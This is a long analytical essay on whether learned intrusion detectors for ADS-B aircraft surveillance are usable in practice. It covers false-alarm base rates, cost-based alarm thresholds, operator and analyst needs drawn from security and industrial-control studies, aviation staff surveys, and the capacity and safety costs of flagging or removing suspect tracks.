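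The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the way the crew flew and monitored the approach. It also found that the radar controller should have kept watching the flight, and it named the FAA's decision to suppress the warning as a contributing factor. Earlier false alarms had led the FAA to make that decision, which removed one of the last defences.

The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day, so better tuning had apparently been possible earlier. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) reports that the FAA then checked all 193 of its sites with the system. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. Test flights also found an area near Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was off without the FAA's knowledge.

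In the example above, each en route centre would get about 336 false alarms a day, nearly 19 times as many as Guam had after tuning. The engineers responsible would be under great pressure to raise the limit or exclude the busiest airspace. If they did, their successors might not know about the change years later.

### What false alarms do to security analysts

A provider would probably ask security analysts, who face far more alarms than controllers do, to investigate many of the detector's alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security operations centre staff and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produced false positives. The title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of the centre's alarms were false and said that "we still have to look at them".

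The interviews showed that "false positive" covers two problems. Sometimes the detector is wrong. More often, according to the analysts, it correctly detects what it was looking for, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. They call this a benign trigger. One customer sold drop-leaf tables, and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. In another case, a team spent time investigating a strange surge in network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. The network engineers sitting next to them knew nothing about it either.

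Many harmless events in air traffic trigger false alarms, such as a military flight that stops broadcasting or engineers taking a radar out of service for maintenance. A more accurate neural network would not remove these alarms, because the data really are unusual. Giving the detector access to maintenance schedules and military flight plans might remove them.

Alahmadi and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and the 99% figure is one person's estimate. They discuss an earlier study, which found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. The distinction between errors and benign triggers explains part of the disagreement, since an analyst can be satisfied with a tool and still be tired of its alarms.

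Measurements from an American supercomputing centre suggest that the 99% estimate was, if anything, too low. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million of the centre's network alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The nine-member security team's monitoring tool raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks and 49% from harmless activity.

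By that measure, precision was more than ten times lower than in the air traffic example. The centre still functioned, partly because from 2020 it dealt with some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the sender's internet address. A provider can't deal with a suspicious aircraft that way. Even with so many network alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from them.

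Ignoring an alarm can be expensive. In 2013, a newly installed detector at the American retailer Target found the malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card details. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a security team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

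Software for screening alerts has improved since then. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies. In tests on company data, one system reduced false positives by 53%. Another, DeepCASE, reduced analysts' workload by about 90% by grouping similar sequences of events so that analysts could judge a whole group at once. A third had a false-alarm rate of 0.001% on the most critical class of alerts while keeping 99.6% of the real ones. That is the rate Axelsson asked for, although this system was used in a single organisation, to screen alerts that other tools had already raised.

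Ndichu and colleagues warn that few of the studies come from working centres and that most rely on public test data or simulations. Even if a 90% reduction carried over to air traffic, it would leave about 740 false alarms a day in the example, and only 1.3% of the alarms would be real.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Moving a detector's alarm limit trades false alarms for missed attacks. Where to put it depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed attack, and p the probability that a particular case is an attack. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. The alarm is therefore worth raising when

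p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.1%. It would then be reasonable for a large majority of alarms to be false.

If half of a neural network's training examples were attacks, developers have to correct its output before comparing it with this limit. They multiply the output's odds by the real odds of an attack, which are 10 to 615,990 in the example. An output of 0.999 has odds of 999 to 1, but the corrected probability is only 1.6%. To match a true probability of 0.1%, the provider would have to set the limit on the uncorrected output at about 0.984 instead of the usual 0.5. This assumes the outputs were accurate probabilities for the training mix, which developers would have to check.

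The table below compares three settings of a hypothetical detector on the same day's traffic. Each missed window counts as a missed attack, and the unit of total cost is the cost of one false alarm.

| Setting | False alarms | Windows missed | Cost if M = 100 F | Cost if M = 1,000 F | Cost if M = 10,000 F |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 7,392 | 0.1 | 7,402 | 7,492 | 8,392 |
| Middle | 616 | 1 | 716 | 1,616 | 10,616 |
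| Strict | 6 | 4 | 406 | 4,006 | 40,006 |
| No detector | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Each setting is the best choice at one of the three ratios. When a missed attack is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the sensitive setting is worse than having no detector.

A missed attack could cause a collision, but treating M as practically infinite would justify an alarm on every aircraft. Ndichu and colleagues come close to this when they describe the damage from a missed threat as "unbounded" and say a false alarm wastes only analyst time. In practice, they recommend setting a limit on the share of real threats that the organisation can tolerate missing, typically under 2%, and then suppressing as many false alarms as possible within that limit. Wickens and Colcombe also accept more false alarms to avoid misses, but they favour a ratio of about four to one, far below 750 to one.

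A missed attack does not necessarily cause an accident, because radar may show the discrepancy, the controller may question the pilot, or collision avoidance equipment may warn the crew. The better these other defences are, the lower M is and the stricter the detector can be about raising an alarm.

F is hard to estimate because it rises with the number of alarms. At five minutes each, the 7,390 daily false alarms in the example would take 616 hours to investigate, or 77 eight-hour shifts. No provider would pay for that, so staff would skip most of them. The sensitive setting detects 9.9 of the 10 attacked windows and the strict one detects 6, but detection helps only if somebody acts on the alarms. If staff responded to every alarm at the strict setting but to fewer than 61% at the sensitive one, the strict setting would stop more attacks. At Guam, the number of warnings that anyone could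 act on fell almost to zero.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on who or what receives it. An analyst loses a few minutes. A controller may lose only seconds, but the distraction can do much more harm if two aircraft are converging at the time. If the alarm makes the controller distrust a genuine aircraft, it also affects air traffic. In the example, about 43 genuine aircraft would be under suspicion at any moment. Where radar covers them, the controller can keep using the radar position. Elsewhere, the controller would have to ask for position reports by radio and leave more space around each aircraft.

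Removing a genuine aircraft from the display could be as dangerous as the attack the detector is meant to catch. F would then equal M, and under the formula, removal would be justified only if an attack was more likely than not. Even when the detector in the example outputs 0.999, the probability of an attack is still far below one half.

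## What operators say they need before they rely on a detector

Staff can act on an alarm only if they can work out what caused it, have the authority to respond and aren't already busy with something else. Researchers have asked people who work in the power, water and manufacturing industries about this in some detail. There is much less published evidence from air traffic controllers and engineers, so their needs are largely inferred from other industries.

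### From alarm to diagnosis

Learned detectors for industrial control systems have done well in many published tests, yet few plants use them. To find out why, Fung, Zeng and Bauer interviewed 18 practitioners who protect such systems (*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, 2025). A related poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the interviewees, so some of them probably sell or advise on alarm systems rather than respond to alarms.

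The practitioners interviewed shared a three-stage workflow. Before an incident, staff set up the detection system and its rules. When an alarm goes off, they diagnose it and coordinate the response. Afterwards, they review past alarms to improve the rules. Researchers have concentrated on using machine learning to raise alarms, but practitioners often struggled more with what came next, especially diagnosis.

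Diagnosis is harder because an unusual reading can have many causes, and one change can affect several readings. If a valve closes, the flow drops, a tank runs low and a pump shuts down, so four readings look wrong. The operator has to trace them back to the valve and then decide whether it failed, a colleague closed it or an intruder did. The FAA had a similar problem in November, when the source of an obvious failure was unclear.

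The practitioners also named barriers to adopting AI, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a model behaves. That seems sensible, but the interviews can't establish whether a pilot would increase trust or whether that trust would be justified. Eighteen interviews are also better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common each one is.

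Nunes, Kayan and colleagues, in *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems* (2024), similarly found from interviews with industry experts that security tools for industrial systems are built on flawed assumptions about their users. Most proposed detectors simply label activity "malicious" or "benign" and give much the same details that administrators of ordinary computer networks receive. A plant operator may not have a network administrator's training and faces a different decision. Taking a network offline may stop an attack, but it can endanger people who depend on the process, much as cutting off a suspect radar can endanger aircraft.

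### Who answers at three in the morning

Norwegian electric utilities must monitor their control systems for security events. For *Practical Barriers in Implementing Intrusion Detection Systems in Control Systems*, Storm and Hagen (2023) interviewed six security experts in five sessions. Four sessions were at power producers and grid companies, and one was at the energy sector's national emergency response team. Storm and Hagen also examined reports from 25 on-site audits between 2013 and 2022.

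The experts saw a lack of staff as the main barrier. Most had no difficulty getting support from senior management, and several comments suggest they already had the necessary skills. They lacked the time to set up a detector properly, tune it and deal with its alarms. At one company, employees handled alerts voluntarily because there was no shift schedule. According to another comment, only companies that used an outside supplier had detection and response around the clock.

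Ten of the audit reports did not cover intrusion detection. The other reports produced these descriptions of what was missing:

| Shortcoming | Times recorded |
|---|---:|
| Implementation still under way | 3 |
| No procedure for responding to security events | 3 |
| No detection and no plans for it | 2 |
| Detection in only some parts of the system | 2 |
| Too few staff to handle events | 2 |
| No procedure for handling software errors | 2 |
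| No procedure for alerting the national response team | 1 |

Missing procedures account for six of the 15 entries and a lack of staff for only two. The auditors did not record why companies fell short, and a shortage of staff could explain some of the missing procedures. Even so, only the interviews support the claim that staffing is the main barrier. Five of the ten companies the researchers approached refused to take part, for reasons that included lack of time and fear of a later audit, so the companies with the worst staffing problems may be missing from the study.

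An air navigation service provider that operates 24 hours a day already has controllers on duty throughout, but it may not have a security analyst who understands surveillance data. Staffing one analyst post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. Buying a detector without paying for those analysts would repeat the Norwegian problem.

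The experts disagreed about outside help. One saw "great value from buying services" and another saw "no value from buying services". They also disagreed about tuning. Some found it slow and difficult, but at least one found it simple in operational technology. A utility whose network rarely changes might well find tuning easier.

Staff also used their detectors to troubleshoot, and found unnecessary traffic and devices that they could remove. One expert thought that the savings from fixing errors covered the whole cost. A surveillance provider could benefit in the same way, since a detector might find a misconfigured router even if no attack ever occurs.

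### What security practitioners think of machine learning

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each between late 2021 and September 2022. The participants included front-line analysts, team leaders, academics who worked with industry, and managers at companies that make security tools. The researchers did not recruit in the European Economic Area or mainland China because of privacy rules, so the sample leaves out staff from most of the European providers that might use learned detectors.

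Most of the practitioners were more concerned about whether machine learning's decisions were correct than about being unable to understand them, which researchers often assume is why analysts reject the technology. They valued machine learning's ability to find subtle patterns but considered false positives a serious problem, and they generally wanted to run machine-learning tools alongside hand-written rules.

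Rules weren't always easier to understand, either. An analyst may struggle with a complicated rule that someone else wrote, especially if that person has left. A provider that prefers rules because engineers can read them should therefore have someone other than the author read them.

Few participants mentioned resistance to deliberate manipulation as an important reason for choosing a tool. Analysts seldom learn about the attacks that get past their tools, so I would give this finding little weight, and a provider still needs the red-team test.

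Mink and colleagues also showed the participants four kinds of explanation: the features that most influenced a decision, the model's confidence, similar cases, and the relevant history of the suspicious file, address or other object. Participants thought methods like these could help them check whether a model worked properly. But they also wanted to understand the event itself and decide what to do next, and existing explanations helped less with that. They asked for links to earlier events and for ways to explore the data themselves. Some worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts.

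AI has improved much since those interviews, but practitioners still have doubts. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), 14 of 18 practitioners lacked confidence that AI systems would correctly share information about cyber threats with other organisations, and 13 expected the systems to introduce inaccuracies. Sharing threat reports is a different task from detecting an intruder, so these results are evidence only of general attitudes.

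### How well attribution methods find the cause

An attribution method is meant to identify which of a detector's inputs led to an alarm. If the detector predicts every reading in a plant, the simplest method ranks the components by their individual squared errors, largest first, before the detector combines those errors into a total.

Other methods test how the detector responds to changes in its inputs. A saliency map shows how quickly the total error would rise or fall if each input changed slightly. The more elaborate LEMNA and SHAP alter the inputs many times and use the results to estimate how much each component contributed.

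The timing of the alarm can spoil all of this. Suppose an attacker forges the reading from a chemical sensor in an invented plant with three sensors, where the detector raises an alarm if the total error exceeds 6:

| | Chemical sensor (forged) | Flow meter | Pressure sensor | Total error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| When the attack begins | 2.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| Two minutes later | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 7.25 |

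At first the forged sensor has by far the largest error, but the total error is too small to trigger an alarm. Two minutes later, the plant has reacted to the false reading, so flow and pressure are also unusual, and the detector has begun to adjust its predictions to the forged values. When it then raises an alarm, the forged sensor is at the bottom of its list.

In a similar case at the SWaT water plant, researchers forged a chemical sensor's reading, which shut down part of the treatment process. A neural network detected the attack more than 100 seconds later, after many other readings had drifted from their expected values.

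Early tests of attribution looked promising but were very small. In one test of ten attacks, the components with the largest errors included the right one eight times. Another test covered only two attacks. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested attribution on 156 manipulations of individual sensors and actuators (components such as valves and pumps). Of these, 67 came from real attacks on SWaT and a related water distribution system, and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. The table below shows how often ranking components by error identified the right one at the moment of detection, for three kinds of neural network and a simpler linear model.

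| Detector | Attacks detected | Right component first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent network | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% |
| Linear model | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% |

The linear model detected the most attacks but was by far the worst of the four at locating them. It predicts each component separately, so when the rest of the plant reacts to a false reading, every reaction looks like a new anomaly. A provider that chose a detector by detection rate alone could pick the one that helps engineers least in locating an attack.

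The more elaborate methods did even worse than the simple ranking at the moment of detection. They improved a great deal when the researchers gave them data starting exactly when the attack did. LEMNA then placed the right component 8% to 11% of the way down the list on average, compared with about 24% before. Operators couldn't do this, because they don't know when an attack began. Combining several methods gave the best results overall, particularly 25 to 50 seconds after detection.

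All the methods did worse on small manipulations. The more elaborate ones did worst on components with only a few settings, such as a valve that is either open or closed, and attackers could confuse attribution by altering several components at once. However, these methods worked about as well on attacks the detector had missed as on those it had found, so they may be more useful to an investigator going through recordings than to an operator during the attack. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* is more optimistic about explanations and describes a system that researchers at the University of Bristol developed to encourage operators to adopt machine learning. That system would be worth testing in the same way.

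### Whether an imperfect list is still useful

Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven people who operated or secured industrial systems, four of whom had used machine-learning detectors. Three described false alarms that wasted effort. Two said alarms lacked the data and context needed to trace a cause.

The participants rated imaginary attribution lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The lists differed in length and in how often they left out the component under attack. The researchers conclude that operators preferred lists of 10 to 20 components. However, the longer lists also tended to have lower error rates. Comparing lists with the same error rate gives a different impression:

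| Chance that the list omits the right component | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 10 components: 4.29 | 20 components: 4.43 |
| 10% | 5 components: 4.14 | 20 components: 3.14 |
| 20% | 2 components: 2.86 | 10 components: 2.86 |
| 30% | 5 components: 2.57 | 20 components: 2.14 |
| 40% | 2 components: 2.00 | 10 components: 1.57 |

The shorter list did better in three comparisons and tied in one. The difference of 0.14 in the remaining comparison is equivalent to one participant choosing a rating one point higher. Participants seem to have wanted a list that contained the answer, even if it also included extra entries. This is only weak evidence, because there were just seven participants and the survey grouped error rates into "low", "medium" and "high". Participants also disagreed, with two generally wanting more information and one wanting less because of the effort of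 checking it.

The best combined method had roughly the survey's medium error rates, at which a list of five components would omit the right one 30% of the time. Participants rated this level of accuracy between slightly and moderately useful. It is reasonable for suggesting where an engineer should start looking, but far too low to justify disconnecting a radar automatically.

### What a controller would need to know

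Attribution is useful at a water plant because each input belongs to a physical component, so if a flow meter ranks highest, the engineer knows where to go. But the inputs to most ADS-B detectors are the altitude, speed and heading of a single aircraft. Even a perfect attribution method might trace an alarm from Chevrot and colleagues' detector to the vertical rate in the 22nd report of a one-minute window, which would barely help a controller judge whether the aircraft was really there.

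A controller would need the explanation in terms of traffic: which aircraft is affected, which sources disagree and by how much, and which position is still safe to use. A useful message might read, "ADS-B position 4 miles west of radar since 14:02. Use radar." It could also show that six nearby aircraft have the same offset, which would suggest interference with satellite navigation rather than a forged flight. If there is only one source, the message should mark the position as unverified, and the provider would need a procedure for that case.

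Most of this information would come from comparing sensors, not from examining a neural network. If a learned detector raises an alarm and no other check can show what is wrong, the alarm should probably go to an engineer or analyst first. An engineer would need to know which sensor or network link had changed, when, and whether anyone had been working on it. An analyst would want to know which machine sent the data and who had access to it.

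A wrong explanation can also do harm. A vague alarm leaves an engineer with several possibilities, but a message that presents the wrong radar as the definite cause could lead the engineer to take a working sensor out of service. Providers should therefore test explanations as carefully as alarms, by measuring how often staff identify the right cause with and without an explanation.

### What aviation staff have said

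The largest published source is a survey by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), released on 4 September 2025 according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. Aviation professionals rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI. These included maintenance, help for pilots during aborted landings and speech recognition for voice communications, but none involved intrusion detection.

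The average rating was 4.4 out of 7, according to EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. The middle of the scale is 4, so respondents were only slightly positive. Two-thirds rejected at least one scenario, which sounds more hostile than it is. If each person had an independent 13% chance of rejecting each scenario, the share rejecting at least one would be

1 − 0.87⁸ ≈ 0.67

Real answers are unlikely to be independent, but the figure is compatible with most people accepting most of the scenarios.

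According to *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), the full report of the survey, respondents' reasons for rejection included doubts about performance, poorly defined limits on where a system should operate, and concerns about accountability and the need for human oversight. Respondents strongly supported regulation in all eight scenarios. Aerospace Testing International reports that they also worried about losing knowledge and skills if AI took over some of their tasks. One scenario was about that risk, so the survey may have prompted some of this concern.

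The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) presented a policy statement on AI in general at its annual conference, calling for AI to be integrated safely while human operators remain central (IFATCA, 2025). In another conference paper, IFATCA (2025) asks about controllers who receive a recommendation from a machine, or are even compelled to obey it: "what liability and skills will they have?" It connects this question with just culture, the aviation principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes.

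When an intrusion alarm marks an aircraft as false, the controller can still keep other traffic away from it, which causes needless delays if the aircraft is indeed false. The controller can also ignore the aircraft, which could lead to a collision if it is real. Controllers can hardly accept such an alarm until the provider has decided who is responsible for each choice. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) describes AI and machine learning as a source of new challenges for controllers' working environment.

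Pilots' associations take a similar view. In a joint position paper, ECA & IFALPA (2025), which represent pilots in Europe and worldwide, ask for transparent, explainable systems and for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. They want humans to keep full control and accountability.

Airservices Australia, an air navigation service provider, rules out AI for any decision making in its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* (2025). A detector that only advised an engineer might comply with that policy, but one that removed aircraft from the display would not.

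These sources contain a good deal about control and responsibility but very little about intrusion alarms, so evidence on diagnosis, staffing and vendors has to come from other industries. Tracing a cause is probably difficult in any large network of sensors. The staffing evidence is less certain to apply, because a national provider may be much larger than a Norwegian utility. Plant operators can also sometimes slow or stop a process while they investigate, but controllers have to keep separating the aircraft already in the air.

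### Six requirements

A provider could turn this evidence into conditions for buying a detector:

- The detector should raise few alarms, and staff should be able to diagnose them. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), three participants received emails about possible anomalies and began ignoring them because of false positives. The provider could set a maximum number of alarms per shift and a maximum time for finding the cause, then measure both in a trial.

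- Each alarm should come with a stated action and a named person who may take it. The Norwegian audits recorded three cases in which a utility had no procedure for security events. SANS's *SEC595*, a course page from a security training company, adds that responses often stall because nobody knows who leads or who has the authority to isolate a control system.

- The developers should train and test the detector on local data, which may mean collecting more data first. SANS cites its own 2025 survey, in which only about one organisation in eight could see every stage of an industrial attack, with the weakest monitoring closest to the physical equipment. Mink and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to decide how much data to collect and how long to keep it. For surveillance, the data should include maintenance records.

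- There should be enough trained staff to tune the detector and answer it at any hour. The evidence for this comes mainly from the Norwegian interviews, although *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier studies, that organisations often lack the capacity to implement and maintain security. An outside service could cover nights, but practitioners disagree about its value, and several comments in Norway stressed the need for people inside the company who can handle an incident.

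- Vendors should disclose how they tuned and tested the detector. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports on researchers in Aachen who compared ways of preparing plant data for a detector. One gave the best accuracy, another the best recall and a third the best combined score for timing and detection. Buyers usually can't tell which of these a vendor aimed for. Disclosure would also address the distrust that Fung and colleagues found, though a pilot on the provider's own traffic would be more convincing than a document.

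- The provider should control when the detector changes. The direct evidence here is the weakest of the six. One Norwegian expert found it hard to keep a detector correctly set up while the systems around it changed. Idaho National Laboratory's *GRAINS Workshop 2026 Guiding Questions* (2026) contrasts rules written for one update a year with a possible three a week. Security staff may want those updates at once, while engineers want time to test them. Running the old and new versions side by side on live traffic would let both groups see which alarms had appeared or disappeared before anyone relied on the change.

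## Where the detector sits and what its alarm may set off

How strictly a provider should apply these conditions depends on what an alarm can set off. A detector could review recordings overnight, or it could remove aircraft from a controller's display within seconds. A mistake that would waste an analyst's time in the first case could cause a collision in the second. Mofolo argues that detection alone is not enough, because air traffic control lacks structured ways of responding to degraded surveillance.

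The table below compares four arrangements, starting with the one that has the least influence on operations.

| Arrangement | False alarm | Missed attack | Detector failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of recordings | An analyst loses time the next day | The recording is still there to search later | Controllers notice nothing |
| Live alarm to security analysts | An analyst investigates and may call an engineer | Controllers are no worse off than today | Silence looks like a quiet day |
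| Warning on the controller's display | The controller gives a genuine aircraft extra room | The false track seems to have passed a check | Unchecked tracks look like checked ones |
| Automatic removal from the tracker | A genuine aircraft may disappear | False data stay in the picture | All data get through, or none do |

### Recordings and live alarms

Analysing recordings needs little new equipment, but it can't help anyone while an attack is under way. ICAO's *AIGD Edition 15.0*, its 2022 guidance on ADS-B for Asia and the Pacific, recommends that providers keep their data for at least 30 days in a replayable form. A detector can go through each day's copy overnight, and developers can run an improved version on the same month of traffic.

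Slow analysis can still lead to action. The FAA spent three years monitoring whether aircraft met its ADS-B rules and found some that broadcast wrong positions, wrong flight identities or invalid addresses. The FAA's *Change to Automatic Dependent Surveillance Broadcast Services* (2017) describes the filter it introduced in January 2018 to keep such data out of its air traffic control systems. A learned detector could feed the same kind of process, in which people study the evidence before they remove any data.

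A live alarm lets an analyst start investigating within minutes. A false alarm does little harm unless the analyst persuades an engineer to disconnect a working sensor. A missed attack leaves controllers no worse off than they are today, as long as nobody has dropped another check because the detector seemed to replace it.

A crashed detector is harder to notice, because attacks are so rare that analysts expect long periods without alarms. The provider could send the detector a known false track through a separate test channel every hour and treat the lack of an alarm as a fault.

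### A warning on the controller's display

Neither aircraft equipment nor air traffic control systems currently detect false satellite navigation signals automatically, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from CANSO, the industry body for air navigation service providers. CANSO recommends software that compares an aircraft's position with its planned track and alerts controllers to possible spoofing.

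Real cases for such alerts are common in some places. Controllers in one region next to a conflict zone filed 2,653 reports of satellite navigation interference in 2024, and the region classified 799 of them as spoofing, or about two a day. Base rates are therefore a much smaller problem for a spoofing detector there than for a detector of forged aircraft, which may never encounter a real case.

ICAO allows providers to show ADS-B reports of low integrity if the display alerts the controller, for example by changing the symbol. Providers may also leave such tracks out. Each aircraft sends values that describe the quality of its position, but CANSO considers these values insufficient on their own. A detector on the ground could add evidence that doesn't depend on the aircraft's own assessment.

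Once some tracks carry a warning, controllers may assume that tracks without one are genuine. The display therefore needs a separate mark for tracks the detector has not checked, and this mark should appear on every track if the detector fails.

### When a false alarm removes an aircraft

Suppose two airliners, 40 nautical miles apart, are flying towards each other at the same altitude and at 450 knots each, in airspace where ADS-B is the only surveillance. They close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so the controller, who plans to turn one of them, has two minutes and 20 seconds before they are within 5 nautical miles of each other.

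The detector now wrongly flags one aircraft, so the tracker discards that aircraft's reports and the track soon disappears. A busy controller may forget the aircraft or assume the track was false all along. The conflict alert can't warn the controller, because it compares tracks and one of the two no longer exists. If the detector classifies traffic in 500-second windows, as in the earlier example, it won't reclassify the aircraft for more than eight minutes, but the two aircraft would meet in two minutes and 40 seconds.

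Their collision avoidance equipment might still save them, but without the detector the controller would have turned one of them. The roughly 43 genuine aircraft under suspicion at any moment in that example average about two per FAA en route centre.

A false warning has already led to a loss of separation because a crew acted on it at once. In June 2024, according to CANSO, spoofing caused an airliner at 37,000 feet to receive a false warning that it was about to hit the ground. The crew climbed without clearance towards an oncoming aircraft at 38,000 feet. Controllers noticed the climb early and told the crew about the other aircraft, and the airliner climbed no higher than 37,400 feet. The controllers could step in because they could see what the pilots were doing. Automatic removal of suspect data would take that picture away.

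An attacker could also exploit automatic removal by making the detector remove a real aircraft, even if they couldn't get a false one past it.

Removing an aircraft's data may be reasonable under conditions like those the FAA sets for its filter. The filter always blocks two addresses that no aircraft should use, which appeared about once a day. For other aircraft, the FAA intends to notify the owner first when possible, and the owner must contact the agency to get the aircraft off the filter. The filter removes one source of data about an aircraft but usually leaves another, since controllers can still see the aircraft on secondary radar wherever there is coverage.

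That works only if the other source is reliable. In August 2024, according to CANSO, every aircraft on one sector's display in the same region jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two at the boundary vanished. Engineers found that interference had affected three of the five radars, which took their time from satellite navigation. They switched the radars to their internal clocks and synchronised the clocks by hand with another time source on the ground. Most multilateration systems are also vulnerable to interference with satellite timing.

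A program that trusted the majority of sensors could have discarded the two good radars that day. Before the tracker drops a source, it should confirm that another source is updating the same aircraft and doesn't get its time from the suspect signals. A cap on how many aircraft or sensors the program may remove without a person's approval would limit the damage from a mistake.

### What each response costs in capacity

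American controllers already use a graded response to doubtful tracks. Under the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, they normally keep aircraft 3 miles apart near airports, where the display combines several sensors. If an aircraft's label shows "ISR" (increased separation required), they must use 5 miles, and if it shows "TRK", they must establish separation that doesn't depend on radar. ISR can mean low confidence in the track, according to an FAA (2012) notice. A provider could let a learned detector trigger a similar label.

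The cost in capacity is easiest to see for a single line of aircraft at one altitude:

flights per hour = ground speed ÷ spacing

| Situation | Ground speed | Spacing | Maximum flights an hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near an airport, normal tracks | 180 knots | 3 miles | 60 |
| Near an airport, doubtful tracks | 180 knots | 5 miles | 36 |
| En route, ADS-B or adequate radar | 450 knots | 5 miles | 90 |
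| En route, no surveillance | 450 knots | 15 minutes | 4 |

The 15-minute figure is an example from ICAO. Runways, wake turbulence and controllers' workload keep real traffic flows lower, but the proportions show how much depends on the response.

Falling back to radar does not reduce traffic flow if the radar supports the same spacing. With a single radar near an airport, FAA rules allow aircraft to be 3 miles apart within 40 miles of the antenna and require 5 miles beyond that. A more precise type of secondary radar extends the 3-mile spacing to 60 miles. An airport 50 miles from an older radar would therefore lose up to 40% of its maximum flow if controllers had to rely on that radar for every aircraft.

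Marking one aircraft as doubtful takes up much less landing capacity. Adding 2 miles to the gaps in front of and behind it takes up 80 seconds at 180 knots, or one and a third landing slots. If 60 aircraft arrived each hour and the xLSTM judged each one once, its false-alarm rate of 1.2% would result in about 0.7 genuine aircraft being marked and roughly one slot being lost per hour. An airport could probably absorb that loss even if nearly every mark was false, though the controllers might soon stop believing the marks.

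Removing an aircraft could reduce airspace capacity far more where there is no radar. At 450 knots, en route aircraft 5 nautical miles apart are 40 seconds apart. Keeping 15 minutes clear ahead of and behind one of them would use up almost 29 more minutes, enough for 43 flights at the original spacing. The controller would more likely give it an altitude of its own, which other flights then couldn't use.

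The sudden change is more dangerous than the delay. ICAO warns that after an unplanned loss of surveillance, aircraft that were safely 5 miles apart no longer meet the separation standard that applies. A controller can't immediately widen the gap between them from 40 seconds of flying time to 15 minutes.

Even when the alarm is right, marking the track leaves controllers steering traffic around an aircraft that doesn't exist. But removing a single false track would save only a slot or two, and wrongly removing a real aircraft could lead to a collision. In an attack with dozens of false tracks, a controller couldn't give room to all of them. The provider would then have to cut traffic and might need to switch off ADS-B for the whole area. A supervisor who can see the remaining radar coverage should make that decision.

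The right response also depends on where the aircraft is. Draft guidance in ICAO's *Progress of the Procedures for GNSS and Data Link Disruption* (2026) says contingency procedures should account for the phase of flight, the time available to respond and the complexity of the airspace. The guidance is non-binding and separates detecting interference from validating it.

### Processing time and time to detect

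Ngamboé and colleagues compare their detectors' processing times, 7.26 seconds for the xLSTM and 2.1 for the transformer, with the 5 to 12 seconds between updates from a rotating radar. They conclude that the xLSTM's time is within the range of radar update intervals but may be too slow for crowded airspace. This comparison makes both networks look better than they should, because a radar between updates shows a position that was correct a few seconds ago, while a controller waiting for a detector to gather evidence may be looking at a false one.

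Processing time is the time between the detector receiving a message and classifying it. Time to detect starts with the first false report. It also includes the wait for enough false reports to make the sequence look suspicious, the wait for any further alarms the provider requires as confirmation, and the time a person takes to respond.

The example below uses their simulated altitude attack, which adds another 82 feet every 10 seconds. It assumes that the network first detects the attack from six false reports, that the provider waits for three alarms in a row, and that an analyst then needs two minutes. Times are counted from the first false report.

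| Event | xLSTM | Transformer | Altitude error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sixth false report arrives | 50 s | 50 s | 492 feet |
| First alarm | 57 s | 52 s | 492 feet |
| Third alarm in a row | 77 s | 72 s | 656 feet |
| Analyst finishes | 197 s | 192 s | 1,640 feet |

The faster network saves five seconds out of more than three minutes and doesn't change the final error. Cutting the analyst's check to 30 seconds would save 90 seconds and leave an error of 902 feet, which is less than the usual vertical separation of 1,000 feet.

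The number of false reports the network needs is unknown, and the assumption of six matters more than anything the computer does. If the network needed a full sequence of 50, the last would arrive after eight minutes and 10 seconds, when the altitude would be wrong by 4,100 feet.

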